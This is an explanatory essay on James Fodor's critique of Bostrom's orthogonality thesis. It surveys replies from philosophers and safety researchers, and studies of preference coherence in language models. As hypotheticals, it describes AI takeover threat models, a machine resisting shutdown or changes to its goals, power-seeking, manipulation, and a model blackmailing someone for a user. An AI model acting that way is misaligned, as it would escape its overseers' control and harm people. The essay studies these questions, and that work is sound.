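# James Fodor's critique of the orthogonality thesis

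## Bostrom's thesis and where Fodor objects to it

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. A machine far more capable than any human could therefore spend its existence on something people would find pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, set out the thesis in a 2012 paper and repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It matters to the debate over AI risk because it rejects the common, reassuring assumption that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to want good things.

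James Fodor, an Australian researcher trained in cognitive science, thinks Bostrom separates intelligence and goals too cleanly. In a series of essays from 2018 and a book review from 2020, he argued that the two are independent in the way Bostrom claims only if "intelligence" means something narrow, roughly skill at prediction and planning. A mind with the full range of human abilities can also examine its own aims, and Fodor thinks such a mind is very unlikely to keep one fixed, simple goal. His argument is mostly conceptual, and he cites little experimental work on goals, so most of the evidence relevant to the dispute comes from other researchers.

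### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He then restated it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. The name evokes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point is a possible agent, and an agent's final goals can't be inferred from its level of intelligence.

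Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which actions would bring about a given end, without judging the end. An agent that does this well is intelligent in Bostrom's sense, whatever its goal. The thesis follows naturally from this definition, since a search for the best plan can serve any goal.

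An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A person who catches a bus to visit a friend, for example, wants the bus ride only because of the visit. Bostrom's thesis covers only final goals. He expects instrumental goals to be much less varied. In the same paper he defends the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which agents with very different final goals will often have the same instrumental goals, such as their own survival, better technology, more resources and the preservation of their present final goals (which he calls goal-content integrity).

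Bostrom's best-known illustration of the thesis is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to make as many paperclips as possible in the part of the universe it can affect. His other examples are a machine that counts the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and one that calculates the digits of pi for ever. He gives these examples at the end of a comparison with aliens. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so one might expect it to care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these at all. Bostrom adds that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. In September 2014, Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014) quoted a near-identical passage, with the slightly firmer wording that there is "nothing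 paradoxical" about such a machine.

### The caveats

Bostrom hedges the thesis more than popular summaries suggest. He presents it as a claim about logical possibility. In a footnote, he says it does not imply that people who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily give it any final goal they chose. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He also admits some "weak constraints" on the thesis. A system with very low intelligence might lack the memory for complicated motivations, and one that can rewrite itself and strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

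Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, because some philosophers use "rationality" to mean something more. His example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is completely indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He will accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, and so highly intelligent in the sense the thesis requires. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must be moved to act on them, a machine might plan flawlessly and yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

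The last caveat concerns David Hume, who held that a belief, even the belief that an action would be good, cannot motivate anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn any number of moral truths without being motivated to act on them. This would support Bostrom's thesis, but he does not want to depend on it. He gives three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them, or engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire. The second possibility is the most vulnerable to Fodor's objection, because Fodor has in mind a machine that can do moral philosophy at least as well as people can.

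Bostrom thinks a superintelligence's behaviour might still be predictable from its designers' intentions, from the human brain it was copied from (if any), or from the instrumental goals that most agents share.

### Fodor's reconstruction of the book

Fodor's target is *Superintelligence*, and he complains that the book rarely makes clear what its overall argument is. So he wrote one out for it. His version has seven premises, here in shortened form:

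1. Someone will probably develop superintelligence in the foreseeable future, meaning decades to centuries.
2. Some superintelligent agent will then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, so that no power on Earth could stop it doing as it pleased.
3. Such an agent would probably capture all or most of the "cosmic endowment", the space and resources within reach in the universe.
4. It would probably put them to uses that conflict with human values.
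5. Work on AI safety has a non-trivial chance of noticeably lowering the probability of this outcome.
6. If so, the expected value of that work is exceptionally high.
7. The effective altruism community ought to direct a large share of its spare money and talent to the cause with the highest expected value.

Fodor calls the outcome of the first four premises the "AI Doom Scenario". All seven premises lead to what he calls the "AI Safety Thesis", that effective altruists should put a large part of their resources into AI safety. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.) The wording is Fodor's, and he allows that Bostrom might put some of it differently. He also says that the sixth and seventh premises are hardly in the book. He took them from discussion within the movement because they connect Bostrom's abstract argument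 to decisions about money and careers.

The orthogonality thesis supports the fourth premise by countering the objection that high intelligence tends to bring good values with it, which would make an all-powerful machine nothing to fear. The thesis does not establish the premise by itself, because the premise concerns what is probable, not just what is possible. Bostrom also needs his further claims that simple goals are probably easier to build than human values, and that even a harmless-sounding goal such as calculating pi would give a powerful machine reason to take resources people depend on.

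Fodor's objection is also about probability. He grants that a machine skilled only at prediction and planning might never question an absurd goal. But he finds it "extraordinarily unlikely" that a machine could write good poetry, reflect on the meaning of life and examine its own desires, and still be convinced that it had reason to do nothing except make paperclips. Bostrom could concede all of this and keep the thesis as he literally stated it, but he would lose much of the support for the fourth premise.

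### James Fodor and the texts of the critique

In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, Fodor calls himself a "longtime student and EA organiser from Melbourne". The University of Melbourne's profile *James Fodor* lists graduate study in physics and economics, a master's degree in neuroscience and a doctoral place at the Centre for Brain, Mind and Markets. According to Rationale Magazine's *About James Fodor*, his doctoral research used computational methods to study how people understand language and use concepts.

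His academic work has stayed close to that subject. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, scanned the brains of 30 people while they read 108 sentences, many of which used almost the same words with the roles exchanged. They compared the brain activity with the way various computer models represented the same sentences. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, matched the brain activity better than a model that ignored word order, but worse than models designed to encode who did what to whom. Even the best models had small correlations with brain activity (0.070, against −0.045 for the transformers, on the sentences that shared most of their words). *Using computational semantics to study meaning in the brain*, a review by Fodor and Suzuki (2026), covers the wider field. This research on meaning offers no direct evidence about whether an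 intelligent system would revise its goals.

James Fodor is not Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher, though the two are easy to confuse because both wrote about language and the mind. At least one online bibliography lists James Fodor's essay *Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4 and other large language models* (2023) under the philosopher's name. Rescorla (2019), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, credits Jerry Fodor's 1975 book with reviving the old idea that people think in a mental language. According to the encyclopedia article *Jerry Fodor*, he died in 2017, a year before James Fodor's critique of Bostrom appeared.

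On 13 December 2018 Fodor posted five linked essays on *Superintelligence* to the forum. His critique of the orthogonality thesis is in Parts 1 and 3. Part 1 contains the seven premises and the central charge, that Bostrom shifts between three senses of "intelligence" and relies on different ones at different stages of the argument. Part 3 addresses the fourth premise directly. Fodor asks why a machine with every human ability would lack the common sense to see that a literal reading of its instructions was ridiculous, whether having a goal is the same as having a motivation, and why a superintelligence should be more attached to its goals than people are to theirs. The other three parts cover the speed of AI progress, the prospects for safety research and the arithmetic of expected value.

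The second place is Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* (2020), about a book by the philosopher Toby Ord on threats to humanity's survival. Ord had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at 1 in 10. In reply Fodor argued that Ord was quietly assuming one type of machine, a reinforcement learner that maximises a reward function (the rule that scores outcomes and so shapes what a system learns to do). It is not clear, he wrote, that humans have anything of the kind. He then offered his own estimate, as a product of four probabilities:

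0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

The 0.5 is the chance that, within the century, someone builds an AI able to outperform humans in essentially all activities. The remaining factors are the chances that it gains the power to displace humanity, has a reason to do so, and either causes extinction or keeps permanent control. The result is about 1/200 of Ord's figure.

Fodor warned readers not to take these numbers very seriously, but they show how much his estimate depends on his view of goals. He thinks a motive for takeover is unlikely largely because an AI need not be a maximiser, and permanent control is unlikely largely because an AI's values could change. If both factors were 1 and the others stayed the same, his estimate would be 0.05, half of Ord's.

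### Later writing on what AI can do

Since 2020 Fodor has written mostly about the abilities of AI systems. In August 2022 he questioned whether an advanced AI could quickly speed up science, build new weapons or manipulate large numbers of people, given how slowly laboratories and factories work. In 2023 he argued that language models store statistical associations between words and would almost certainly not exceed human performance across a wide range of tasks within five or ten years. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argued that high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, are poor evidence of general ability. In May 2025 he rejected forecasts of human-level AI by 2030. His April 2026 post, *Against Credulous AI Hype*, criticised the reception of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced but not yet released. Mythos had succeeded in 72% of attempts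 to exploit a mock-up of Firefox with some of its defences missing, but full success fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed two bugs that the model kept relying on.

The texts of 2018 and 2020 are still the main sources for Fodor's view of orthogonality. The benchmark paper is about measurement, and the essays of May 2025 and April 2026 are about forecasts and evidence of capability, so none of these adds to the argument about final goals.

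Progress has undercut several of Fodor's doubts about capability, most clearly in mathematics. In *Line Goes Up?* he objected that FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by experts, requires only numerical answers, so a model might score well through elaborate guesswork. In July 2025, five months after the paper, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where full marks require a complete written proof. AI systems also write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so guesswork would not pass. Two of Fodor's other claims are just as outdated. In May 2025 he said he knew of no case where language models had significantly accelerated any part of scientific research, and in a forum comment he read GPT-5 as a sign of massive diminishing returns.

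His methodological complaints have held up better. A test score still needs separate evidence that it predicts performance on real work, and his point about the two Firefox bugs is a fair correction to the headline figure regardless of what later models can do. One reader replied to *Against Credulous AI Hype* that people have confidently announced fundamental limits of language models since the models first appeared, without much success.

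This has only a limited bearing on Fodor's argument about goals, which concerns a machine that already has the whole range of human abilities. The argument could be sound even if he was wrong about when such a machine would arrive. But in 2018, when a commenter objected that a program could possess common sense and still choose its actions by maximising a fixed function, Fodor replied in part that such methods had been around for decades without producing anything close to human-level AI. That part of his reply is much weaker now than it was then.

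## Three meanings of "intelligence"

Fodor's main complaint about *Superintelligence* is that Bostrom spends almost no space on what intelligence is, and so slides between three different ideas of it. Fodor numbers them:

- Intelligence(1) is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do.
- Intelligence(2) is general cognitive effectiveness measured as one quantity, somewhat like IQ.
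- Intelligence(3) is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

He thinks someone can be intelligent in one of these senses but not in another. Intelligence(1) covers many abilities, which may help each other, hinder each other or be unrelated, so a single number may not capture it. IQ tests mostly measure memory and reasoning with words, shapes and numbers, so a high score does not guarantee skill at planning. Planning is only one of the many things people do with their minds.

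### The argument in steps

Set out in order, Fodor's argument runs as follows:

1. Bostrom's case for danger is sound only if "intelligence" means the same thing all the way through.
2. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for Intelligence(3). A machine that can only predict and plan may have neither the ability nor the inclination to question its goal, however absurd.
3. To take control, Bostrom's machine would use six "cognitive superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity.
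4. Prediction and planning would not supply all six. Intelligence(1) would, because a machine with it already matches or beats people at essentially everything.
5. Intelligence(1) also includes pondering moral dilemmas, arguing about what makes a good life and criticising one's own goals. A machine that did all this well would be very unlikely to hold on to an absurd goal.
6. So no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both the takeover and the absurd goal likely.

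Fodor finds a similar shift in meaning in Bostrom's account of a quick takeoff, in which a machine that overtakes humans improves itself faster and faster. Designing AI is a human cognitive task, so a machine with Intelligence(1) would be good at it. But exponential growth requires a single quantity whose growth speeds up its own further growth, which is Intelligence(2), and a set of separate skills may contain no such quantity.

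He summed up his view in a table, which rates four outcomes under each meaning:

| Outcome | Intelligence(1) | Intelligence(2) | Intelligence(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| Gains all six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Has absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Keeps its goals unchanged | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

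Fodor calls these judgements "necessarily vague and subjective", and he derives none of them from data.

The "absurd goals" row matters most for the orthogonality thesis. Fodor puts "likely" under Intelligence(3), which is stronger than his argument allows. He argued that a bare planner would not question an absurd goal once it had one, but this doesn't show how often anyone would give it such a goal. He puts "unclear" under Intelligence(2), presumably because a single score doesn't show whether a machine can examine its aims. His "highly unlikely" under Intelligence(1) depends on the fifth step above, which infers that a machine able to criticise a goal is unlikely to keep it.

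The machine in the Intelligence(1) column already has every superpower, so changing that one entry from "highly unlikely" to "likely" would make the column describe a very dangerous machine, even without a quick takeoff. Bostrom's defenders could also challenge the superpowers entry under Intelligence(3) by showing that a good enough planner could take over. Most replies to this kind of argument challenge one of these two entries.

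### Possible in principle and likely in practice

Fodor's argument doesn't refute the literal thesis, because something can be extraordinarily unlikely and still possible. But it could weaken arguments that use the thesis to show that AI is dangerous.

Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, gave this gap a whole forum post. Cooper thinks people use the same name for three claims:

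- High intelligence could go with almost any motivation, so an AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- There is a substantial chance that an AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so an AI is almost certain to be unfriendly.

Arguments about what is possible support only the first claim on the list. Cooper worries that people defend that claim and then act as if they had established the others. In a small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Both polls are too small to show how common the confusion is.

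Some defenders of the thesis draw only a modest conclusion from it. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal can exist, and says AI designers should take this mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. But he also challenges Fodor's claim that the thesis depends on Intelligence(3). Armstrong's human-level AI must do every task at least as well as an average person, including writing ironic limericks and debating the role of religion in politics. He argues that if people can build such a machine, they could give it any goal that some human has had, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. Minds with Intelligence(1) could therefore have a wide range of goals, though the range doesn't include wanting only paperclips.

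The distinction has also shaped more recent work. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says only that skill at means-ends reasoning "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals. Orthogonality in this sense supports little more than caution before releasing a capable system. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted in April 2026 on the discussion site LessWrong, concedes that orthogonality is logically possible but disputes how likely it is. It claims that where agents compete and improve themselves, goals that favour greater intelligence and keeping options open will tend to prevail. Critics replied that the thesis concerns which minds someone could design, and that of course competition favours some goals over others. Even if the post is right, its conclusion isn't reassuring, because the goal it predicts will prevail is the growth of intelligence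 itself, which doesn't guarantee a place for humans.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that uses science fiction to improve robot behaviour, is unusual in offering data. It reports that its results appear to challenge the thesis, because systems approaching general intelligence naturally acquire common sense. That would be evidence about what current training tends to produce, but it can't show that every capable machine must have common sense and act on it.

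A later step in the argument that AI is dangerous has a similar gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but denies that the agent would seek it by any means. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that supporting a forecast of catastrophe requires showing that AI agents would lack such scruples to an extreme degree.

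Fodor also relies on the possibility claim. In Part 3 he argues that, by the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, including goals that would stop it spreading through the cosmos. It might value unspoiled nature, keep its activities within the solar system or try to use few resources. This is a fair reply on Bostrom's own terms, and Fodor adds that developers might plausibly choose such goals. But he admits he doesn't know how likely they are, so his argument has the same weakness he finds in Bostrom's.

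### Whether planning is enough for danger

Müller and Cannon (2021), two philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, made much the same charge as Fodor in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, without citing him. They reduce the case for danger to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, like a person's but greater, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal that the machine never examines. If the word has two meanings, the conclusion doesn't follow. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, since the orthogonality thesis would then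 hold only for that part.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general must keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the foot soldier, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about things outside the game and realise, say, that it needs electricity. They ask why a machine that could do that would not also ask whether winning at chess was worth it.

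The example of the general is less helpful than they suppose. She gives up a battle to win the war, but she doesn't have to ask whether the war is worth winning. A machine could likewise revise all its plans and still pursue one fixed goal.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replied along these lines in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental and thinks both premises can use that meaning. If he is right, Fodor was wrong to rate the superpowers highly unlikely under Intelligence(3). A planner that wants paperclips has a reason to become good at science, language and persuasion. Häggström's redefinition removes the charge of equivocation, but it leaves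 open whether the planner would manage to acquire these skills, which Fodor argued take much more than planning.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Fodor and denies that a real intelligence could keep planning and values apart at all. He appeals to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what is relevant without checking everything. At roughly 30 possible moves a turn for 60 turns, a game of chess has

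30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is far less tidy than chess. No agent can examine every option, so an intelligent one needs values that tell it what deserves attention. Heylighen thinks language models absorb such values from human writing along with their knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them.

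The calculation shows that exhaustive search is hopeless for any goal, but not that an agent with one goal can't take shortcuts. The best chess programs play far better than any human by learning which positions are promising, with winning as their only goal. What they learn to treat as relevant serves that goal and need not resemble human values. Heylighen also overstates his case about language models. He says there is zero probability that one would propose human flesh as raw material for paperclips, yet elsewhere in the paper he allows that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss. He expects safeguards to prevent this, but those safeguards would be unnecessary if the model's values always ruled it out.

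### Whether a capable mind could keep an absurd goal

Müller and Cannon consider a machine that does have every human ability. They imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. According to the usual story, it could work out that bribery would help it win, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it would apparently never think that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the machine could have the first set of thoughts but not the second.

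Häggström answers that calling a thought "accessible" to a machine could mean that the machine can consider it, or that the machine can also come to accept it. A superintelligence could consider any thought that a person can, but it would not accept that the moon is made of green cheese, and more intelligence would make it less likely to. For a machine that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged, the machine is right to reject the claim that killing everyone has negative utility in that sense.

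He then takes up four ways in which, as Müller and Cannon suggest, a superintelligence might end up keeping its goal:

- *It can't reflect on its goals.* Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can do whatever people can.
- *It can reflect but doesn't.* He thinks it sometimes would, though how often may depend on its design.
- *It reflects but never revises its goals.* He thinks this is nearly right.
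- *It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.* He rejects this too, because by an AI's goal he means whatever it acts to achieve.

His argument for the third possibility imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to care about preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal. Häggström allows for unusual exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopted ecosystem preservation, and promise to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The machine would then change its goal to get more paperclips.

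Häggström grants that most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and that would compel anyone who knew them to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it. He also admits some circularity. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems were a worthier goal than paperclips, Häggström replied that in that case paperclips had never really been its final goal. This assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of the kind in dispute. Fodor could object to this without appealing to objective morality, because he doubts that a mind with every human ability would judge everything by one fixed standard. Häggström shows that such a mind could consistently keep an absurd goal if someone built it with a fixed standard, but he gives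 no reason to think that capable machines will turn out this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, offers a different argument in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article he edited with others. Suppose aliens credibly offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They could estimate how many paperclips a plan would produce, search for plans that produce more, and remember to eat along the way. Yudkowsky argues that if a mind can do this for pay, some possible mind could do it because it wants paperclips.

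This is a good answer to anyone who thines only a stupid machine could devote itself to paperclips, since the paid planners have every human ability. It is less effective against Fodor, because a person who takes the aliens' money still has human reasons for wanting it and can examine those reasons. The example therefore doesn't show that a bare desire for paperclips would survive the same examination. Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis, that an agent pursuing paperclips is possible, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in how it reflects on itself. He accepts that special difficulties in continuing to pursue such a goal would count against the thesis. Fodor's prediction, if correct, would be such a difficulty.

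Aaron Gertler replied to Fodor on the forum in 2018 that some of the world's most famous intellectuals have made dreadful moral errors. He wrote that a person can have a deep grasp of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and great social skill while wanting things that would cause enormous suffering. Some very intelligent people would gladly fill the world with their own nation or religion. These examples show that being able to reflect on life doesn't guarantee benign aims. But these goals are not simple ones like making paperclips, and people do sometimes abandon them, so the examples don't show that a capable mind would keep a goal for ever.

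Gertler's reply also exposes a gap in Fodor's table. The table rates the chance of absurd goals, but Bostrom's fourth premise requires only that the machine's goals conflict with human values. An AI might conclude, after careful philosophical reasoning, that existence is on balance bad, and try to end all life. Gertler observed that the depth of its reasoning would do little to reassure people. Fodor answered Gertler's comments about self-improvement but did not address this point.

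## Whether an intelligent agent needs a single final goal

Fodor's doubts about a mind with one fixed standard, like Häggström's paperclip maximiser, go back to Part 3 of his 2018 series, where he objects that Bostrom never explains what a final goal is, how many an agent can have, or how having one leads to action.

### Goals and motivation

Fodor thinks "motivation" can mean either an inner drive to do or get something or a consideration that gives an agent a reason to act. He reads Bostrom as meaning the drive. But Bostrom's chapter on the will of a superintelligence soon switches from motivation to goals without explaining how they are related, and Fodor thinks either can exist without the other. A person can have the goal of quitting smoking or exercising more without any motivation to act on it. Someone in a rioting crowd may be strongly motivated without having a clear objective, and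 curiosity can drive people who have no particular goal. People readily say that a heat-seeking missile or a chess program has a goal, but Fodor doubts that either is motivated, since engineers simply designed it to work towards an outcome.

Fodor cites no data for these examples, but public-health researchers have studied two of them. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed a 2022 survey of American adults. About 68% of smokers wanted to quit and 53% had tried in the past year, but only 9% had recently succeeded. Many smokers therefore act on the goal of quitting but fail because nicotine is addictive.

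Exercise fits Fodor's description better. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite an analysis in which 46% of people who intended to exercise did not. Across other studies, intentions explained only 23–28% of the variation in how active people were. Intentions were also unstable. In one study, 71% of the variation in daily intentions came from the same people changing their minds from day to day. According to *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, medium-to-large changes in what people intend produce only small-to-medium changes in what they do in experiments.

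These findings show that stated goals predict action only weakly. They are weaker evidence about final goals, because most people who want to quit smoking or exercise more want to do so for the sake of their health. Bostrom could reply that when people fail to act on these goals, other things they value for their own sake, such as comfort, mattered more to them at the time. He also wrote that an agent may "have" a set of motivations only if they are functionally integrated with its decision-making. On that view, a goal that never affects any decision isn't the agent's goal.

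### One final goal, several or none

Fodor asks whether an agent can have more than one final goal, and whether it needs any. He also asks whether every goal might serve a more basic one, without end, or whether goals might form a network in which each supports the others and none is fundamental. For example, a person might work to support a family, value the family partly for its company, and value that company partly because it makes work bearable. Fodor says Bostrom often writes as if a superintelligence would be devoted to exactly one final goal.

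Decision theory offers a partial answer. Suppose an agent can compare any two outcomes, and that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. For any finite list of outcomes, it is then possible to give each one a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. A machine that wanted both paperclips and staples, and cared half as much about a staple, could rank outcomes by

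U = paperclips + 0.5 × staples

This machine has two final goals but behaves as if it had one, and it has as much reason to gather resources as a pure paperclip maximiser. The same is true of an agent with a network of goals, as long as its choices are consistent.

Bostrom's argument can therefore hold even if an agent has several final goals. What those goals are still matters, since a machine that wanted paperclips and also cared about people might refuse to harm anyone to get more metal. An agent with no final goals would be a bigger problem for his argument, because a system that only reacted to each situation by rule might have no consistent ranking of outcomes, and so no general reason to seek power.

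### The dilemma about anthropomorphism

Fodor expects Bostrom to object that all this projects human psychology onto machines. He replies that words such as "goal", "motivation" and "will" get their meaning largely from their use for humans and other animals. If they mean roughly the same thing when applied to an AI, then the way human goals work is relevant evidence. If AI goals work in a totally different way, Bostrom should define a new concept instead of using these words. If nobody knows which is true, Fodor thinks Bostrom's argument is premature.

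Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the comments that an AI's goal is whatever process it uses to select actions. This gives Bostrom the definition that Fodor demanded. It involves no feelings or drives, so it applies equally well to a person, a missile and a superintelligence.

However, very little follows from a definition this broad. A thermostat also has a process for selecting actions, but nobody expects it to seek resources or resist being replaced. To conclude that an agent would do these things, Bostrom has to assume a process that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure. Shah acknowledged that people tend to assume, without saying so, that the process will be simple and will maximise a function, and he disliked assuming this of every superintelligent system. Another commenter thought that human motivation fits the model, as one abstract and many-sided final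 goal. That may be true, but a model flexible enough to fit any behaviour can't be used to predict what a particular machine will do.

Fodor's dilemma also omits the possibility that a word may apply to machines only in part. Computer memory, like human memory, stores and retrieves information, but nobody concludes from human forgetfulness that a hard disk will misremember a file. "Goal" could likewise mean steering towards an outcome, without the other features of human goals. Evidence from humans would then show that some intelligent agents hold their goals loosely, but not that an AI would. Shah's definition thus answers Fodor's complaint about the word but does not settle whether a capable AI would be a maximiser.

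### Maximising, satisficing and habit

Fodor took up that dispute in his 2020 review. Ord had written that an intelligent agent would resist attempts to change its reward function and would seek resources to get more reward. Fodor agreed that reward maximisers would do this, but replied that people often behave differently. They act as satisficers, accepting an outcome that is good enough without searching for the best one, follow habits and rules of thumb, and avoid risk.

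Risk aversion doesn't belong on this list, because a maximiser can be averse to risk. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the money it has. It will take a guaranteed $40 (utility 6.3) over an even chance of $100 or nothing (expected utility 5), although the gamble pays $50 on average. Satisficing is a real alternative to maximising, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because a satisficer accepts a plan that is good enough, and a harmful plan might qualify.

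Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the best-developed version of Fodor's point. Grace argues that perfect maximising requires too much computation for any physical system, so every real system that pursues goals, including a person, is at best a "pseudo-agent", which pushes towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. A household robot might run on a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules, and could tidy reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to make the house tidier. If stronger maximisers tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to buy weaker ones, much as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules.

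But Grace also says that humans, who may not be very far along the scale, already seem enough like maximisers to be alarming. This is a problem for Fodor, because people satisfice and follow habits, yet they have conquered their neighbours throughout history.

Shah agreed with Fodor's criticism of Ord but thought Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* had a better argument for Ord's conclusion. Russell argues that AI researchers have traditionally tried to build machines that optimise whatever objective they receive, so the field will produce maximisers unless it changes course. A third participant in the discussion objected that in modern machine learning the training algorithm receives the objective, and the trained system may end up wanting something else, or nothing so definite. If so, Russell's argument describes researchers' aims more accurately than the systems they produce.

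Experiments on habits give Fodor only limited support, because in those described here habits sometimes interfered with people's goals but did not replace them. Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value, and habitual if it can persist regardless. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak tests can mistake goal-directed actions for habits. In three experiments reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, people learned that pressing a key made a reward more likely, and some of them practised for three days. When the researchers changed the rule so that pressing made the reward less likely, those with three days' practice cut back just as much as those with less. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*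 did find evidence of habits: heavy practice slowed people down when they had to change a response under time pressure.

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) bears on Fodor's doubt that humans have a reward function. The researchers asked people to invent single-player games with a score, and represented each game as a program that takes a record of what a player did and returns a number. These programs can combine several conditions and require things to happen in a certain order. People can evidently adopt goals that a reward function describes well. But the researchers asked for games that could be scored, which excluded goals that can't be. Inventing such a game also doesn't show that a person has a single reward function throughout life.

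### Whether language models have consistent preferences

Since 2025, researchers have also looked for stable preferences in language models. These studies came after Fodor's argument, and he plays no part in them. In each study, "preferring" an outcome means only choosing it more often.

The main evidence against Fodor comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose one. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and tested how well this formula matched the choices:

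P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the gap in utility into a probability. A good match means one ranking, plus some random noise, accounts for the choices. The match improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

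Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, steadily increasing whatever made the statement attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 rival statements. A consistent chooser should pick a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same rival. On average, models passed this test for only 59.5% of the statement-and-rival pairs, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, passed for 80.1%. Yet when two versions of a statement appeared side by side, the models picked the better one 97% of the time.

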